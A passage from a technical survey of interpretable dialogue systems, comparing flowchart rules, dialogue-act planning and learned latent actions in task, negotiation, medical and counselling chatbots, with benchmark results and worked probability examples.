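    if it fails: apologise
```

Shayanfar and colleagues give an example with a bank customer who reports suspicious transfers and supplies an account number and PIN, but no name. CoDial asks for the name because the rule requires all the identifying details. SGP-TOD, in which a language model reads the flowchart and chooses the action itself, skips the name and asks about the fraud. They say they picked this example to favour CoDial, but it shows how the rules help with diagnosis. If CoDial had also skipped the name, a developer could print the slots and would suspect the language model if the name slot held a made-up name, or the rule if the slot was empty.

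### CoDial's results

Shayanfar and colleagues used two benchmarks. STAR contains conversations in which human operators followed flowcharts, and accuracy on it is the share of turns on which the system chooses the operator's action. MultiWOZ contains conversations about bookings and searches that followed no flowchart. Its success rate measures how often the system gave users the information they asked for, and its BLEU score measures how closely the system's wording matches the human reply.

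| System | Readable decision? | STAR accuracy | MultiWOZ success | MultiWOZ BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDial with GPT-5-mini | Yes | 60.2 | 70.8 | 4.3 |
| AnyTOD | Yes, hand-written program | 68.0 (easier test) | 47.6 | 3.4 |
| SGP-TOD | No | 53.2 | 72.5 | 9.2 |
| SAM | No | 49.8 (easier test) | – | – |
| MARS, trained on MultiWOZ | No | – | 78.0 | 19.6 |
| DARD, tuned for MultiWOZ | No | – | 88.3 | 12.1 |

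On STAR, the two readable systems did best. AnyTOD and SAM had an easier test because they had trained on tasks with similar flowcharts. On MultiWOZ, CoDial came close to SGP-TOD but fell well behind the systems built for that benchmark, and its fixed sentences lowered its wording score a lot.

CoDial's lead over SGP-TOD on STAR is less certain than it appears, because the two systems used different language models and Shayanfar and colleagues adjusted the flowcharts to fit the recorded conversations better. With the original flowcharts, a version of CoDial that used GPT-4o-mini scored only 51.1. A comparison that keeps the language model and the adjusted flowcharts the same is more informative. In that comparison, the GPT-4o-mini version scored 60.1 with its rules in place, and accuracy fell to 47.0 when the language model chose every action itself. During testing, the researchers reset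 the program's state after each turn to match the human conversation, so an early mistake could not affect later turns as it might in real use.

CoDial still relies on an opaque language model to choose some actions and to fill the slots. On STAR, the model chose a quarter of all actions, mostly simple ones such as saying goodbye, and matched the operator on only about half of them. On MultiWOZ, the GPT-4o-mini version had every slot right on just 28.4% of turns. When Shayanfar and colleagues replaced its slots with the correct values, the success rate rose from 54.6% to 75.3%. This is close to an intervention test, and the result is good, because correcting the readable state improves what the system does. It also means that much of the error arose in slot filling, before any readable rule was applied.

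In a small human study, three graduate students with a general knowledge of computing compared the states and replies of CoDial and SAM on 50 conversation turns. They preferred CoDial's reply in 70.7% of judgments when asked which made more sense given the conversation, and in 68.7% when asked which fitted the flowchart. They preferred SAM's in about 5% and 6% respectively, and the rest were ties. On a five-point scale for how easy it was to understand how the system had arrived at its state, CoDial averaged 4.27 and SAM 2.46.

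Three people are too few to support conclusions about users in general, however many turns they rate. These three were also closer to developers than to the lawyers and doctors CoDial is meant for. The preference questions measure reply quality, and SAM is an older and weaker system. The ratings of ease are more relevant, but people can think they understand a system when they do not. After seeing a sample of the code, the students rated their confidence that they could fix a faulty reply at 3.3 out of 5, but they were not asked to fix one or to predict what the system would say next.

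### Showing the state or enforcing it

Putting the flowchart into a language model's instructions would be simpler, but the model may not follow it. In *DialFork*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) use the term "procedural hallucination" for cases where an agent gives fluent, individually plausible replies but skips, repeats or reorders the required steps. For instance, it might announce that it has booked a flat viewing before asking which flat. Checking the facts in each sentence may not reveal the fault, because it lies in the order of the conversation.

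*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 703 simulated customer-service conversations. One agent had the whole procedure in a single long prompt. The other received one step at a time, and a separate program worked out the next step from the results. A conversation scored zero if the agent made any missing, extra or misplaced call to the company's software. Otherwise, its score was the share of details the agent passed on correctly. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the long prompt and 0.717 with the program. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.649 with the program, better than GPT-4o without it.

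When nothing went wrong, GPT-4o scored about the same without and with the program (0.871 and 0.873). With the program, its score rose from 0.511 to 0.857 when a piece of software failed, and from 0.309 to 0.530 when the customer lacked some information. The researchers' company, Observe.AI, uses the stepwise design for more than 6,000 calls a day. As in CoDial, the language model could still get details wrong. For example, it might replace a customer's credit score of 720 with 700, a sample value from the software's description.

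Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, separated showing a state from enforcing it. A user gave an agent a project of 15 steps, then asked for the steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once unless the user ordered a repeat. The underlying model, Qwen3-235B, answered without reasoning at each turn. These are the shares of projects that it completed without error:

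| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist of steps | 55% |
| An instruction at each turn, based on the state | 84% |
| The same instruction, with a program that blocks forbidden steps | 98% |

In one conversation with the checklist, the model wrote that a step was already marked as done, then booked it again. The state shown on screen was correct, but the model's action contradicted it. This is the clearest evidence here that displaying a state does not ensure that the reply follows it.

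Reasoning at each turn narrowed these gaps, and for a frontier model it largely made up for the lack of enforcement. The advantage of strict rules may therefore shrink as models improve. Enforcement can also do harm. In a different benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from free text when to act, showing it the record worked at least as well as enforcement, and a smaller model did worse with enforcement than with only the conversation. The blocking program relied on a language model's judgment of the text and enforced that judgment even when it was wrong. A health chatbot with strict rules could enforce a similar misreading, because deciding whether a user is in danger means interpreting free text, whereas a state can easily show whether she has given her date of birth.

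### The cost in fluency and coverage

Critics of readable designs usually object that they sound stilted and can only handle what somebody anticipated. Wahde and Virgolin reply that there is no fundamental reason why interpretability must reduce performance. Results on tasks with a definite procedure support their view, since adding rules to the same language model improved performance. However, DAISY's low recall supports the objection about coverage, and CoDial's BLEU scores partly support the one about wording, although BLEU is a poor measure of fluency because a good reply can use different words from the human reference.

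*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model translates between the conversation and a set of commands, while ordinary software carries out the business rules. The rules can then stay readable without the system having to recognise a fixed list of phrases.

*Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a Farsi therapy chatbot over eight days with 66 participants from the general public. All three used GPT-4o. One moved through 12 explicit stages, one had the same therapy instructions in a single prompt, and one had no therapy instructions. Participants rated the staged version the most natural, at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.04 and 3.21 for the others, possibly because its messages were much shorter. Ratings of trust, empathy and satisfaction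 did not differ significantly. The staged version also had a long-term memory and a better way of choosing exercises, so its higher rating may not be due to the stages alone. Its dialogue flow was not fully readable, because a language model judged when the user had said enough to move on. Still, the result suggests that explicit structure doesn't have to make a chatbot sound mechanical.

The closest comparison with an established rule-based health chatbot involves Woebot. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to a rule-based or a generative version for two weeks. Both were trial versions unavailable to the public, and the researchers worked for Woebot's maker. Users reported nearly the same satisfaction (24.0 for the rule-based version and 23.5 for the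 generative one) and sense of a bond with the chatbot (3.9 for both).

The two versions differed most in how well they understood users. When the chatbot restated a user's problem, users confirmed it had understood correctly 69% of the time with the rule-based version and 98% with the generative one. A rule-based system that misreads three problems in ten may send people to the wrong exercise, however clear its rules are. This favours using a neural network to interpret the user's input, which Wahde and Virgolin allow.

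The generative version was tightly constrained. It had the same limited set of exercises as the other version, and software screened every message to and from the user. Reviewers found no breach of the safety rules in its 2,207 generated replies, but a rate of one breach in 700 would be consistent with that result even if the replies were all independent. One reply that broke no rule told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The trial was too small to test for differences between the versions, and it used language models from 2023 or earlier. It did not measure whether either version improved users' mental health.

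Users may want more than either version offered. *It happened to be the perfect thing* reports interviews with nineteen people who used generative chatbots for their mental health. They described feeling deeply understood, getting a wide range of advice, and working through problems with role-play and fiction. These themes seemed newer than those in earlier research on rule-based chatbots, where users already valued a listener who was always available and did not judge them. An expert who draws a dialogue flow would have to foresee such uses to include them. If the system passes everything else to a language model, it becomes opaque in the conversations the expert did not foresee.

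## Choosing a dialogue act before writing the reply

A flowchart only covers conversations that its designer foresaw. Two-stage generation is less demanding. At each turn, a model first chooses what kind of reply to give by picking from a list of dialogue acts that people have named, such as asking, reflecting or advising. The same model or a second one then writes a reply to carry out that act. A clinician who sees "advise" on the screen knows what the reply is supposed to do, even in a conversation that nobody planned.

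### Two acts and one reply

With $c$ for the conversation so far, $a$ for an act and $r$ for a reply, the probability of a reply is

$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid c)\; p(r \mid c, a).$$

The sum runs over all the acts on the list. Each term is the chance that the system chooses an act, multiplied by the chance that it writes this reply after choosing that act.

For the user who has slept three hours a night since changing her tablets, the system might give "ask" a probability of 0.6 and "advise" 0.4. Two possible replies account for part of the total probability, and other wordings account for the rest.

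| Reply | Under "ask" | Under "advise" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When did you change them?" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32 |
| "Please call whoever prescribed them." | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.38 |

Summed over both acts, the advice is more likely than the question. But many systems keep only the most likely act, $a^* = \arg\max_a p(a \mid c)$, and generate the reply from $p(r \mid c, a^*)$. Here that act is "ask", which makes the question five times as likely as the advice, so the user will probably see the question instead.

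The shortcut does give a clinician a single act to look at. If the system sums over both acts, no single act accounts for the reply, since 0.06 of the 0.38 comes from "ask" and 0.32 from "advise". The system could also draw an act at random, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and write the reply from it. Over many runs this produces the same replies as the full sum, and every run still has one act on record. Displaying the probabilities would help with any of these methods, because a clinician may want to look more closely at an act with probability 0.6 than at one with 0.99.

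An intervention test would check whether changing the act changes the reply. In the table, changing the act from "ask" to "advise" raises the chance of the advice from 0.10 to 0.80. If the two columns were identical, the formula would still be correct and the system would still display an act, but the act would not affect the reply.

### Early systems for chat and bargaining

Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, built an early two-stage chatbot for casual conversation. Six of their seven dialogue act labels indicate whether an utterance keeps to the topic or switches to a new one, and whether it is a statement, a question or an answer. The seventh covers greetings, thanks and similar remarks. Three people labelled 500 conversations from a Chinese forum and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect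 agreement and 0 is chance level). A classifier trained on these labels was 70.1% accurate, and the researchers used it to label the 9 million conversations they trained the chatbot on.

The chatbot's policy network reads the earlier utterances and their acts and picks the most likely next act. A second network writes the reply from that act, given as a special word, and the last two utterances. After training both networks, Xu and colleagues let two copies of the chatbot talk to each other and applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. The score rewarded long and relevant conversations. They adjusted only the policy network, partly to stop the replies from drifting away from human language.

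Three judges rated the replies. The best chatbot without acts produced relevant and interesting replies 18.0% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the two-stage chatbot and 27.3% after reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning raised the share of senseless or irrelevant replies from 27.9% to 34.1%. Conversations with human testers lasted 5.58 turns on average, compared with 4.54 for an earlier chatbot that had reinforcement learning but no acts.

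The acts show that the chatbot kept people talking by changing the topic more often. After reinforcement learning, it changed the topic at least once in 48.1% of its conversations with people, up from 38.1%, and in 94.4% of its conversations with a copy of itself, up from 65.4%. A developer can count these changes from the acts without reading thousands of conversations, and would certainly want to know about them in a counselling chatbot.

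Xu and colleagues also had the chatbot write replies to the same set of conversations under each act. Statements meant to change the topic averaged 8.21 words, compared with 5.57 for statements meant to keep to it, and used more words that were new to the conversation, so the act does affect the reply. However, Xu and colleagues did not measure whether replies written under a question act were questions. Their labels can also be hard to apply. In one example, someone cannot come to lunch because of a holiday, and the chatbot chooses to switch topic with a question. It then asks about plans for the holiday, which arguably keeps to the topic.

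He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, gave the act more control over the words. Their system haggles over second-hand goods, using 6,682 conversations in which hired workers bargained over real advertisements. It has three parts:

1. A parser made of simple rules turns each message into an act, so "I am willing to pay $15" becomes `propose(price=15)`.
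2. A manager, which is a neural network, reads the earlier acts and the details of the sale and chooses the next act, including any price.
3. A generator looks up sentences that people used for the same kind of act, prefers those said in similar contexts, and fills in the chosen price.

The manager plans the next act without access to the words of the conversation. The generator receives those words because an act such as `inform` leaves out what the other person asked. But it can choose only among sentences labelled with the planned act, and it has to insert the planned price, so the reply largely has to follow the plan unless a sentence is mislabelled. For instance, the parser that assigns the labels treats words such as "no" and "not" as signs of disagreement, so it would probably mislabel "No problem, it's a deal".

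He et al. compared this system with a network that wrote its messages word by word. They trained both to imitate people, then used reinforcement learning with three different rewards. Hired workers bargained with each version and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonable and human its behaviour was. Human partners scored 4.3.

| Training | Word by word | With acts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 |
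| Rewarded for its own profit | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Rewarded for a fair deal | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Rewarded for a long conversation | 1.9 | 3.0 |

When the word-by-word network and the system with dialogue acts were trained only by imitation, the difference between them was not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning then badly damaged the word-by-word network's language. With two of the rewards, the network produced only three different sentences, and one version kept repeating "it's in good condition condition". A network that chooses words directly can raise its reward by changing its wording in ways that break the grammar. In the system with acts, reinforcement learning could change only the sequence of acts, and the sentences still came from people.

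A system could use good language and still negotiate badly. The one rewarded for profit learned to insist on its price, and only 22% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 84% for the system trained by imitation alone. It had practised against a simulated partner that gave in after a few refusals, whereas real people got annoyed. He and colleagues also built a version that set prices with a hand-written rule, always offering to split the difference. It closed 75% of its deals and scored 3.6 for human behaviour, the highest among their systems on this task. They could add such a rule because prices were a separate, readable part of the plan.

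### From an act to words

Even when the reply must follow the chosen act, a reader may want to know which part of the act produced which words. *Interpretable NLG for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Heterogeneous Rendering Machines* (Li and Yao, 2020) presents a wording module that tracks this. The module receives only the act and its details, not the rest of the conversation. For each word or phrase, a switch selects one of three components. The first copies a detail exactly, the second rewords a detail, and the third supplies filler such as "is" and "a".

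For example, one act contains the name Cocum, the type "coffee shop", a rating of "5 out of 5" and a location near Café Sicilia. Its sentence describes a coffee shop near Café Sicilia called Cocum "with a high customer rating". The record marks "Cocum" as copied from the name and "high customer rating" as reworded from "5 out of 5". In another example, "not family-friendly" becomes "an adult restaurant". The record correctly shows where the phrase came from, which would help a developer find the cause of the unfortunate wording.

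Li and Yao used the slot error rate to measure how closely the text followed the dialogue act. This rate is the number of missing and superfluous details in the text divided by the number of details in the act. The better of their two versions with a strict switch had error rates between 0.18% and 0.70% on four collections of restaurant, hotel, laptop and television descriptions. This demanding check works because a price or a name is easy to find in a sentence, but there is no equally simple way to measure whether a reply has reflected someone's grief.

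Fifteen people checked 200 examples of the links between details and words. They judged 87.2% of the details correctly linked with this strict switch. When the module blended the predictions of all three writers, the score fell to 62.1%, although the sentences came slightly closer to the human reference texts. Switching or blending is the same choice as picking one dialogue act or summing over several, but made for each word.

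The records are more trustworthy for copied words than for reworded phrases. If the switch selects the copying writer, that writer produced the word. For reworded phrases, the link to a particular detail comes from attention weights, which show how heavily the network drew on each detail. Li and Yao cite researchers who doubt whether such weights explain much. The 15 checkers could judge only whether these links were plausible, not whether they reflected how the network produced the phrases.

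### One turn in PsyProbe

Counselling systems built on large language models use much more detailed plans. *PsyProbe* is designed for the early phase of counselling, when a counsellor tries to understand the problem before suggesting solutions. In a published conversation, a user worries that everyone else has settled into a career. The transcript contains only the messages, so the intermediate entries below are illustrations based on the system's definitions.

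1. The system extracts a user state. It flags "everyone" as a possible overgeneralisation and files the user's statements under six headings: the current problem, recent triggers, what keeps the problem going, long-standing vulnerabilities, strengths, and effects on daily life. It also infers a belief, such as "I have fallen behind", and a wish, such as a stable job.
2. It updates its memory and scores each heading for missing information. It adds 0.40 if the content is missing, 0.45 if the evidence is weak, 0.20 if the source of the entry is weak and 0.15 if nothing changed this turn, up to a maximum of 1. An empty heading therefore scores 1, and the system writes candidate questions for the headings with high scores.
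3. It picks a counselling code from a list of eight and writes a short rationale. Here it might choose "complex reflection" because the user has implied more distress than she has stated. It then picks a second code from a different category, such as "open question".
4. It writes an act plan for each code. The question might aim to explore how comparison sustains the anxiety, without judging the user for it.
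5. It drafts a reply from the plan, the memory, the user's message and the candidate questions.
6. A critic checks the draft and decides whether to keep, add, replace or remove a question, giving a reason.

In the transcript, the reply observes that the user seems to have become more anxious from comparing herself with others, and asks how these comparisons affect her anxiety.

The developers recruited 27 people in Korea. Each person discussed one personal concern in three sessions of up to 20 minutes, in random order. One session was with a GPT model given a simple counselling prompt, one with PsyProbe running on GPT-4o, and one with a certified counsellor. The participants gave the first three ratings below, and a certified counsellor rated how well the systems understood the core issue.

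| Measure | GPT | PsyProbe | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (1–5) | 2.87 | 3.72 | 4.19 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.84 | 4.52 |
| Wish to continue (0–2) | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| Share of utterances that ask a question | 26.3% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Understanding of the core issue (1–5) | 1.15 | 3.37 | – |

PsyProbe was clearly better than the simple prompt at getting people to talk, but hardly better at empathy. Some of the improvement may come just from asking more questions, and a one-line instruction might also have made the model do that.

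The developers also removed parts of the system and compared its replies with what the human counsellor had said at the same point. The full GPT-4o version scored 0.5540 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The score fell to 0.5477 without the user state and to 0.5470 without the candidate questions and the critic. Without the codes and act plans it fell only to 0.5525, and the score on one measure of shared words rose very slightly.

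The developers suggest that such measures cannot detect the difference a plan makes, because two replies can carry out the same counselling intention in different words. They may well be right, but the writer also has the user's message, the memory and the candidate questions, so it might have produced much the same reply without a plan. Either way, the result is awkward for interpretability, because removing the codes and act plans made the least difference, and those are what a clinician would read to learn what a reply was meant to do.

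The critic can also make the reply differ from the act plan. Its listed inputs are the draft, the recent conversation, a short summary, the missing information and the candidate questions, but not the plan. If the planned codes were "simple reflection" and "affirm", the critic could still add a question, and a clinician would then need to see the critic's decision as well as the plan.

One published reply from the full system suggests speaking to a supervisor again, recommends considering a transfer and ends with a question. The codes for that turn do not appear beside it, so a reader can't tell whether the system had planned to give advice.

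*PSY-STEP* (2026) is another counselling system built around planned actions.

### Planning in a medical consultation

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, with a dialogue agent that talks to the patient and a slower agent that plans the care. Before each reply, the dialogue agent plans what to ask or answer, writes a draft, and revises it against a set of criteria. It keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current care plan across several visits.

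The slower agent retrieves about six relevant documents from a collection of 627 clinical guidelines, drafts four care plans and merges them into one. Software forces its output into a fixed structure: an analysis of the patient, objectives, then tests and treatments with citations. This guarantees the plan's format, though not its medical content. The slower agent may take up to a minute, while the dialogue agent replies in a few seconds, so a reply can rely on a plan that predates the patient's latest message.

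Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary-care physicians on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Trained actors played the patients by text chat, and specialists rated the results without knowing who had produced them. For first visits, the specialists judged AMIE's plan appropriate in 88% of cases, compared with 74% for the physicians, and its treatment recommendations precise enough in 94%, compared with 67%. On later visits, overall appropriateness did not differ significantly, but AMIE's treatments remained more precise.

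These results concern the quality of conversations and care plans. Specialists rated plans from questionnaires that AMIE and the physicians completed after each visit. A good questionnaire answer does not show that each message to the patient followed the plan behind it.

In a later clinical study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for safety reasons. None had to, although one corrected AMIE for placing a patient's past surgery in the future. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3% by the earlier calculation. The study also excluded patients who needed emergency care or came about their mental health.

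Of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE had listed the eventual diagnosis for 90% and ranked it first for 56%. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their care plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The researchers stored AMIE's care plans without showing them to patients or clinicians, so the study could not test whether a readable plan helps clinicians catch mistakes.

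### Whether the reply follows the plan

In most of the newer systems, the writer receives the plan and the conversation together. For example, the prompt in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) tells the writer to follow an assigned strategy precisely, but it also includes the dialogue history and recommends reflecting or validating feelings before making one small supportive move. If the assigned strategy is to ask a question, the prompt still gives the writer the information to do something else and some encouragement to do it.

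*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro et al., 2026) comes close to testing this on recent models. It defines ten therapeutic moves, such as inquiry, interpretation and skill building, and offers them as tools that a model calls before it replies. A classifier then labelled the move in each reply, and it agreed with five psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other. When models had four attempts at a turn, at least one reply matched the human therapist's move 63% of the time with the tools and 55% without them. Putting the same list of moves in the prompt had little effect.

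So having to choose a move changes how models behave. But Baldo and colleagues compared the replies with the therapists' moves, not the moves the models had called. A model could call "challenge" and then write a sympathetic reflection, and their main results would not show the mismatch. Comparing each call with the label on the reply would be a simple next step.

They also found that models generally ask more questions than therapists do, whereas GPT with a simple prompt in the PsyProbe study asked far fewer than the counsellor. The studies used different models, prompts and languages, but a plan that improves one model's replies by adding questions could worsen those of a model that already asks too many.

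Most of this research measures how good the replies are. Direct checks of adherence are less common:

| Study | What the writer sees besides the plan | What the researchers measured | Adherence to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Last two utterances | Reply quality, conversation length | Changed the act and found different wording, but did not check that replies performed it |
| He and colleagues | Whole conversation, but limited to sentences for the planned act | Deals, human-like behaviour | Largely built in, not scored |
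| Li and Yao | Nothing else | Similarity to human text, missing or extra details | Scored directly |
| PsyProbe | User's message, memory, candidate questions | Ratings, question rate, similarity to a counsellor | Not scored |
| Palepu and colleagues | Conversation and patient record | Quality of conversations and care plans | Not scored |
| Baldo and colleagues | Conversation | Match with therapists' moves | Not scored against the chosen move |

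*FiSMiness* (2025), a system for emotional support, adds a rating of whether the reply matches the strategy. Zheng and colleagues checked replies against plans when they trained MOCC-R1. Both checks measure agreement, which is weaker evidence than an intervention test.

In PsyProbe, a tester could take the user with the sleep problem, replace "open question" with "advise", and generate the reply 20 times under each code. She would also need to rebuild the act plan, since its goal and key points would otherwise still be written for a question, and record what the critic changed. Counsellors who did not know the codes could then label the replies. If 15 of the 20 replies gave advice under "advise" and 3 did so under "open question", the code would have made a large difference, whereas 15 and 14 would suggest that it had little effect on the reply.

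Disagreement among human labelers limits how exact such a test can be. The psychologists in Baldo and colleagues' study reached an average agreement of 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.34 for challenging a belief and 0.19 for supporting change. When experts agree this little on whether a reply challenges the user, nobody can say with much confidence whether the system carried out a plan to do so.

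Designers can make replies follow the plan more closely in several ways. They can hide the conversation from the writer, as Li and Yao do, provided that the plan contains everything the reply needs. This is easy when the reply needs only a restaurant's name and price, but much harder when the user is talking about a bereavement. They can limit the writer to approved sentences for each act, which makes replies less varied. Or they can have a separate classifier label each draft and reject those that do not perform the planned act. If the classifier is accurate, every reply that reaches the user will carry out the plan, even though the writer has read the whole conversation, but a classifier that fails to recognize some kinds of advice will let them through unplanned.

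A clinician can see from a binding act what the reply does, but not why the policy chose that act. PsyProbe writes a rationale for each code, but that rationale is itself the output of a language model. An act can also be too coarse to separate replies that a clinician would judge differently. "Advise" covers both telling a user to call her prescriber and telling her to stop taking her tablets tonight, and a clinician who saw only the label would have no reason to object to either.

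## Plans the model learns without labels

Labelled dialogue acts require a lot of human work, much of which must be repeated for each new subject. For example, the bargaining rules that He and colleagues wrote would not help recognise a patient's fear.

A model can instead learn, without labels, to group utterances by what they do and give each group a number, called a latent action. It can then choose a latent action before it writes a reply, just as systems with named acts choose an act. This saves most of the labelling, but someone still has to work out what each number means.

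### Encoding an utterance and rebuilding it

The usual way to learn such codes is with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder takes an utterance $x$ and outputs a probability $q(z \mid x)$ for each possible code $z$. The decoder takes a code drawn from these probabilities and is trained to rebuild the utterance from it, word by word. A code with ten possible values cannot hold a whole sentence, so training favours codes that keep the information most useful for rebuilding it.

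The designer also picks a prior $p(z)$, a default distribution that might make all codes equally likely. Training penalises the encoder when its probabilities stray from the prior. With the penalty in place, a designer can draw a code from the prior and expect the decoder to turn it into a sensible sentence. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \text{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)), \qquad \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

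The first term increases as the decoder rebuilds the utterance more accurately. The second is the penalty, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

The decoder often learns to ignore the code, a failure known as posterior collapse. Researchers have proposed many remedies, and *λ-VAE* (2026) adds another.

### Why the code ends up empty

Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018), in *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*, traced the problem to the penalty. Let $q(z)$ be the share of all utterances that receive code $z$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm splits the average penalty in two:

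$$\mathbb{E}_x[\text{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))] = I(Z, X) + \text{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)).$$

The first part, $I(Z, X)$, is the mutual information between utterance and code, which measures how much information the code carries about the utterance. The second part measures how far the overall code distribution is from the prior. Minimising the whole penalty therefore pushes the code towards carrying no information about the utterance.

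Suppose a health chatbot has only four utterances, all equally likely: "When did it start?", "How bad is the pain?", "Please see a doctor" and "Try to rest today". It has two codes, equally likely under the prior. The table gives the loss, in bits, for three ways to use the codes. The reconstruction loss is 2 bits if the decoder must choose among all four utterances and 1 bit if the code narrows them to two.

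| Use of the codes | Mutual information | Distance from prior | Rebuilding cost | Total with usual penalty | Total without mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for questions, one for advice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chosen at random | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same code for everything | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

When one code stands for questions and the other for advice, the code carries 1 bit of information, and the usual penalty is also 1 bit. Using the code saves the decoder 1 bit, so the total is the same as for random codes. The usual objective therefore doesn't favor an informative code, and ignoring the code is easier because an untrained decoder hasn't learned what any code stands for.

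Zhao and colleagues dropped the mutual information from the penalty and called the result DI-VAE. In the last column, the informative code now scores better. The rest of the penalty still discourages the model from giving every utterance the same code. To compute it, they average the encoder's output over a small batch of utterances, usually 30. With a batch of one, this becomes the ordinary penalty.

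The objective rewards informative codes whether or not the groups make sense to people. In the example, if one code covered "When did it start?" and "Please see a doctor", and the other covered the remaining two utterances, all the totals would be the same as in the first row. In a real network, similar sentences are probably easier to rebuild from a shared code, which favors sensible groups, but the formula doesn't require them.

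On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of written English, the ordinary discrete-code method learned codes that had zero mutual information with the sentences. Two known remedies raised this to 0.286, while DI-VAE reached 1.18 without them. DI-VAE also rebuilt sentences better, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words the decoder chooses between) of 52.5 compared with 70.8.

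### Grouping utterances by their neighbours

In a second version, DI-VST, the decoder predicts the previous and next utterances instead of rebuilding the current one. Utterances that appear in similar contexts therefore tend to share a code even if their words differ. For example, DI-VST would group "Can I get a restaurant" with "I am looking for a restaurant", while DI-VAE might give them separate codes.

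Zhao and colleagues compared the two on 13,118 everyday dialogues from DailyDialog and 2,400 telephone calls from Switchboard, which people had already labelled. Each utterance received three codes with five possible values each, so "How are you?" became 1-4-2. They then measured homogeneity, which is 1 if all utterances with the same code have the same human label, and 0 if the codes don't help predict the labels.

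| Human label | DI-VAE | DI-VST |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue act, everyday dialogues (5 acts) | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Emotion, everyday dialogues | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Dialogue act, telephone calls (42 acts) | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Topic, telephone calls | 0.08 | 0.13 |

DI-VAE did better on the acts in the telephone calls, perhaps because telling 42 acts apart depends more on the exact words. None of the scores is high, and homogeneity is a lenient measure, since a model that gave every utterance its own code would score a perfect 1.

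### From a code to a reply

To use the codes in a dialogue system, Zhao and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. The trained encoder assigns a code to every reply in the training data.
2. A policy network learns to predict that code from the conversation before the reply.
3. A writer network learns to produce the reply from the conversation and the code.

When the system is in use, the policy selects a code and the writer generates a reply from it. The encoder takes only the reply as input. In earlier models it also took the preceding conversation, so the same code could mean different things in different conversations, and nobody could name its meaning from the replies alone.

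The writer still sees the conversation, so it might ignore the code. To check, Zhao and colleagues generated replies using codes drawn from the policy, then ran the encoder on each reply to see if it returned the same code. With DI-VAE, the codes matched for 93.5% of replies in conversations with an in-car assistant, 88.4% in the everyday dialogues and 84.7% in the telephone calls. With DI-VST, the figure for the telephone calls was only 57.3%. Extra training that penalised mismatches raised the DI-VAE figures to between 93.6% and 94.8%.

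This comes close to an intervention test, but the replies were sorted by the model's own encoder, which also supplied the penalty in the extra training. People might sort them differently. Still, the decoder seems to use the code. In the everyday dialogues, the policy's top DI-VAE code matched the code of the real reply only 35.8% of the time, so the conversation only loosely determines the code. The generated replies matched their assigned code more than nine times out of ten, which probably would not have happened if the decoder ignored it.

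A code, like a named act, can be too coarse. When a user asks where a friend lives, the DI-VST system assigns a probability of 0.93 to a code that people had named "give loc info", and a typical reply gives Jill's address. The DI-VAE system assigns 0.34 to a code with the same name, but one of its replies is about a Comfort Inn seven miles away.

### Learning the state as well

In this design only the reply has a readable code, and the system's record of the conversation remains a long list of numbers. Madan, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models*, replaced that record with a single numbered state. Their latent state tracking network picks the new state $z_i$ from the previous state and the user's latest message $x_i$, then writes the reply $y_i$ from the new state alone:

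$$p(z, y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(z_i \mid z_{i-1}, x_i)\; p(y_i \mid z_i).$$

This is the strict pipeline with learned states instead of named ones, so the developers can list the most likely replies for each state before anyone uses the system. With 32 states and ten replies for each, a clinician could read all 320 replies in an afternoon and delete the dangerous ones.

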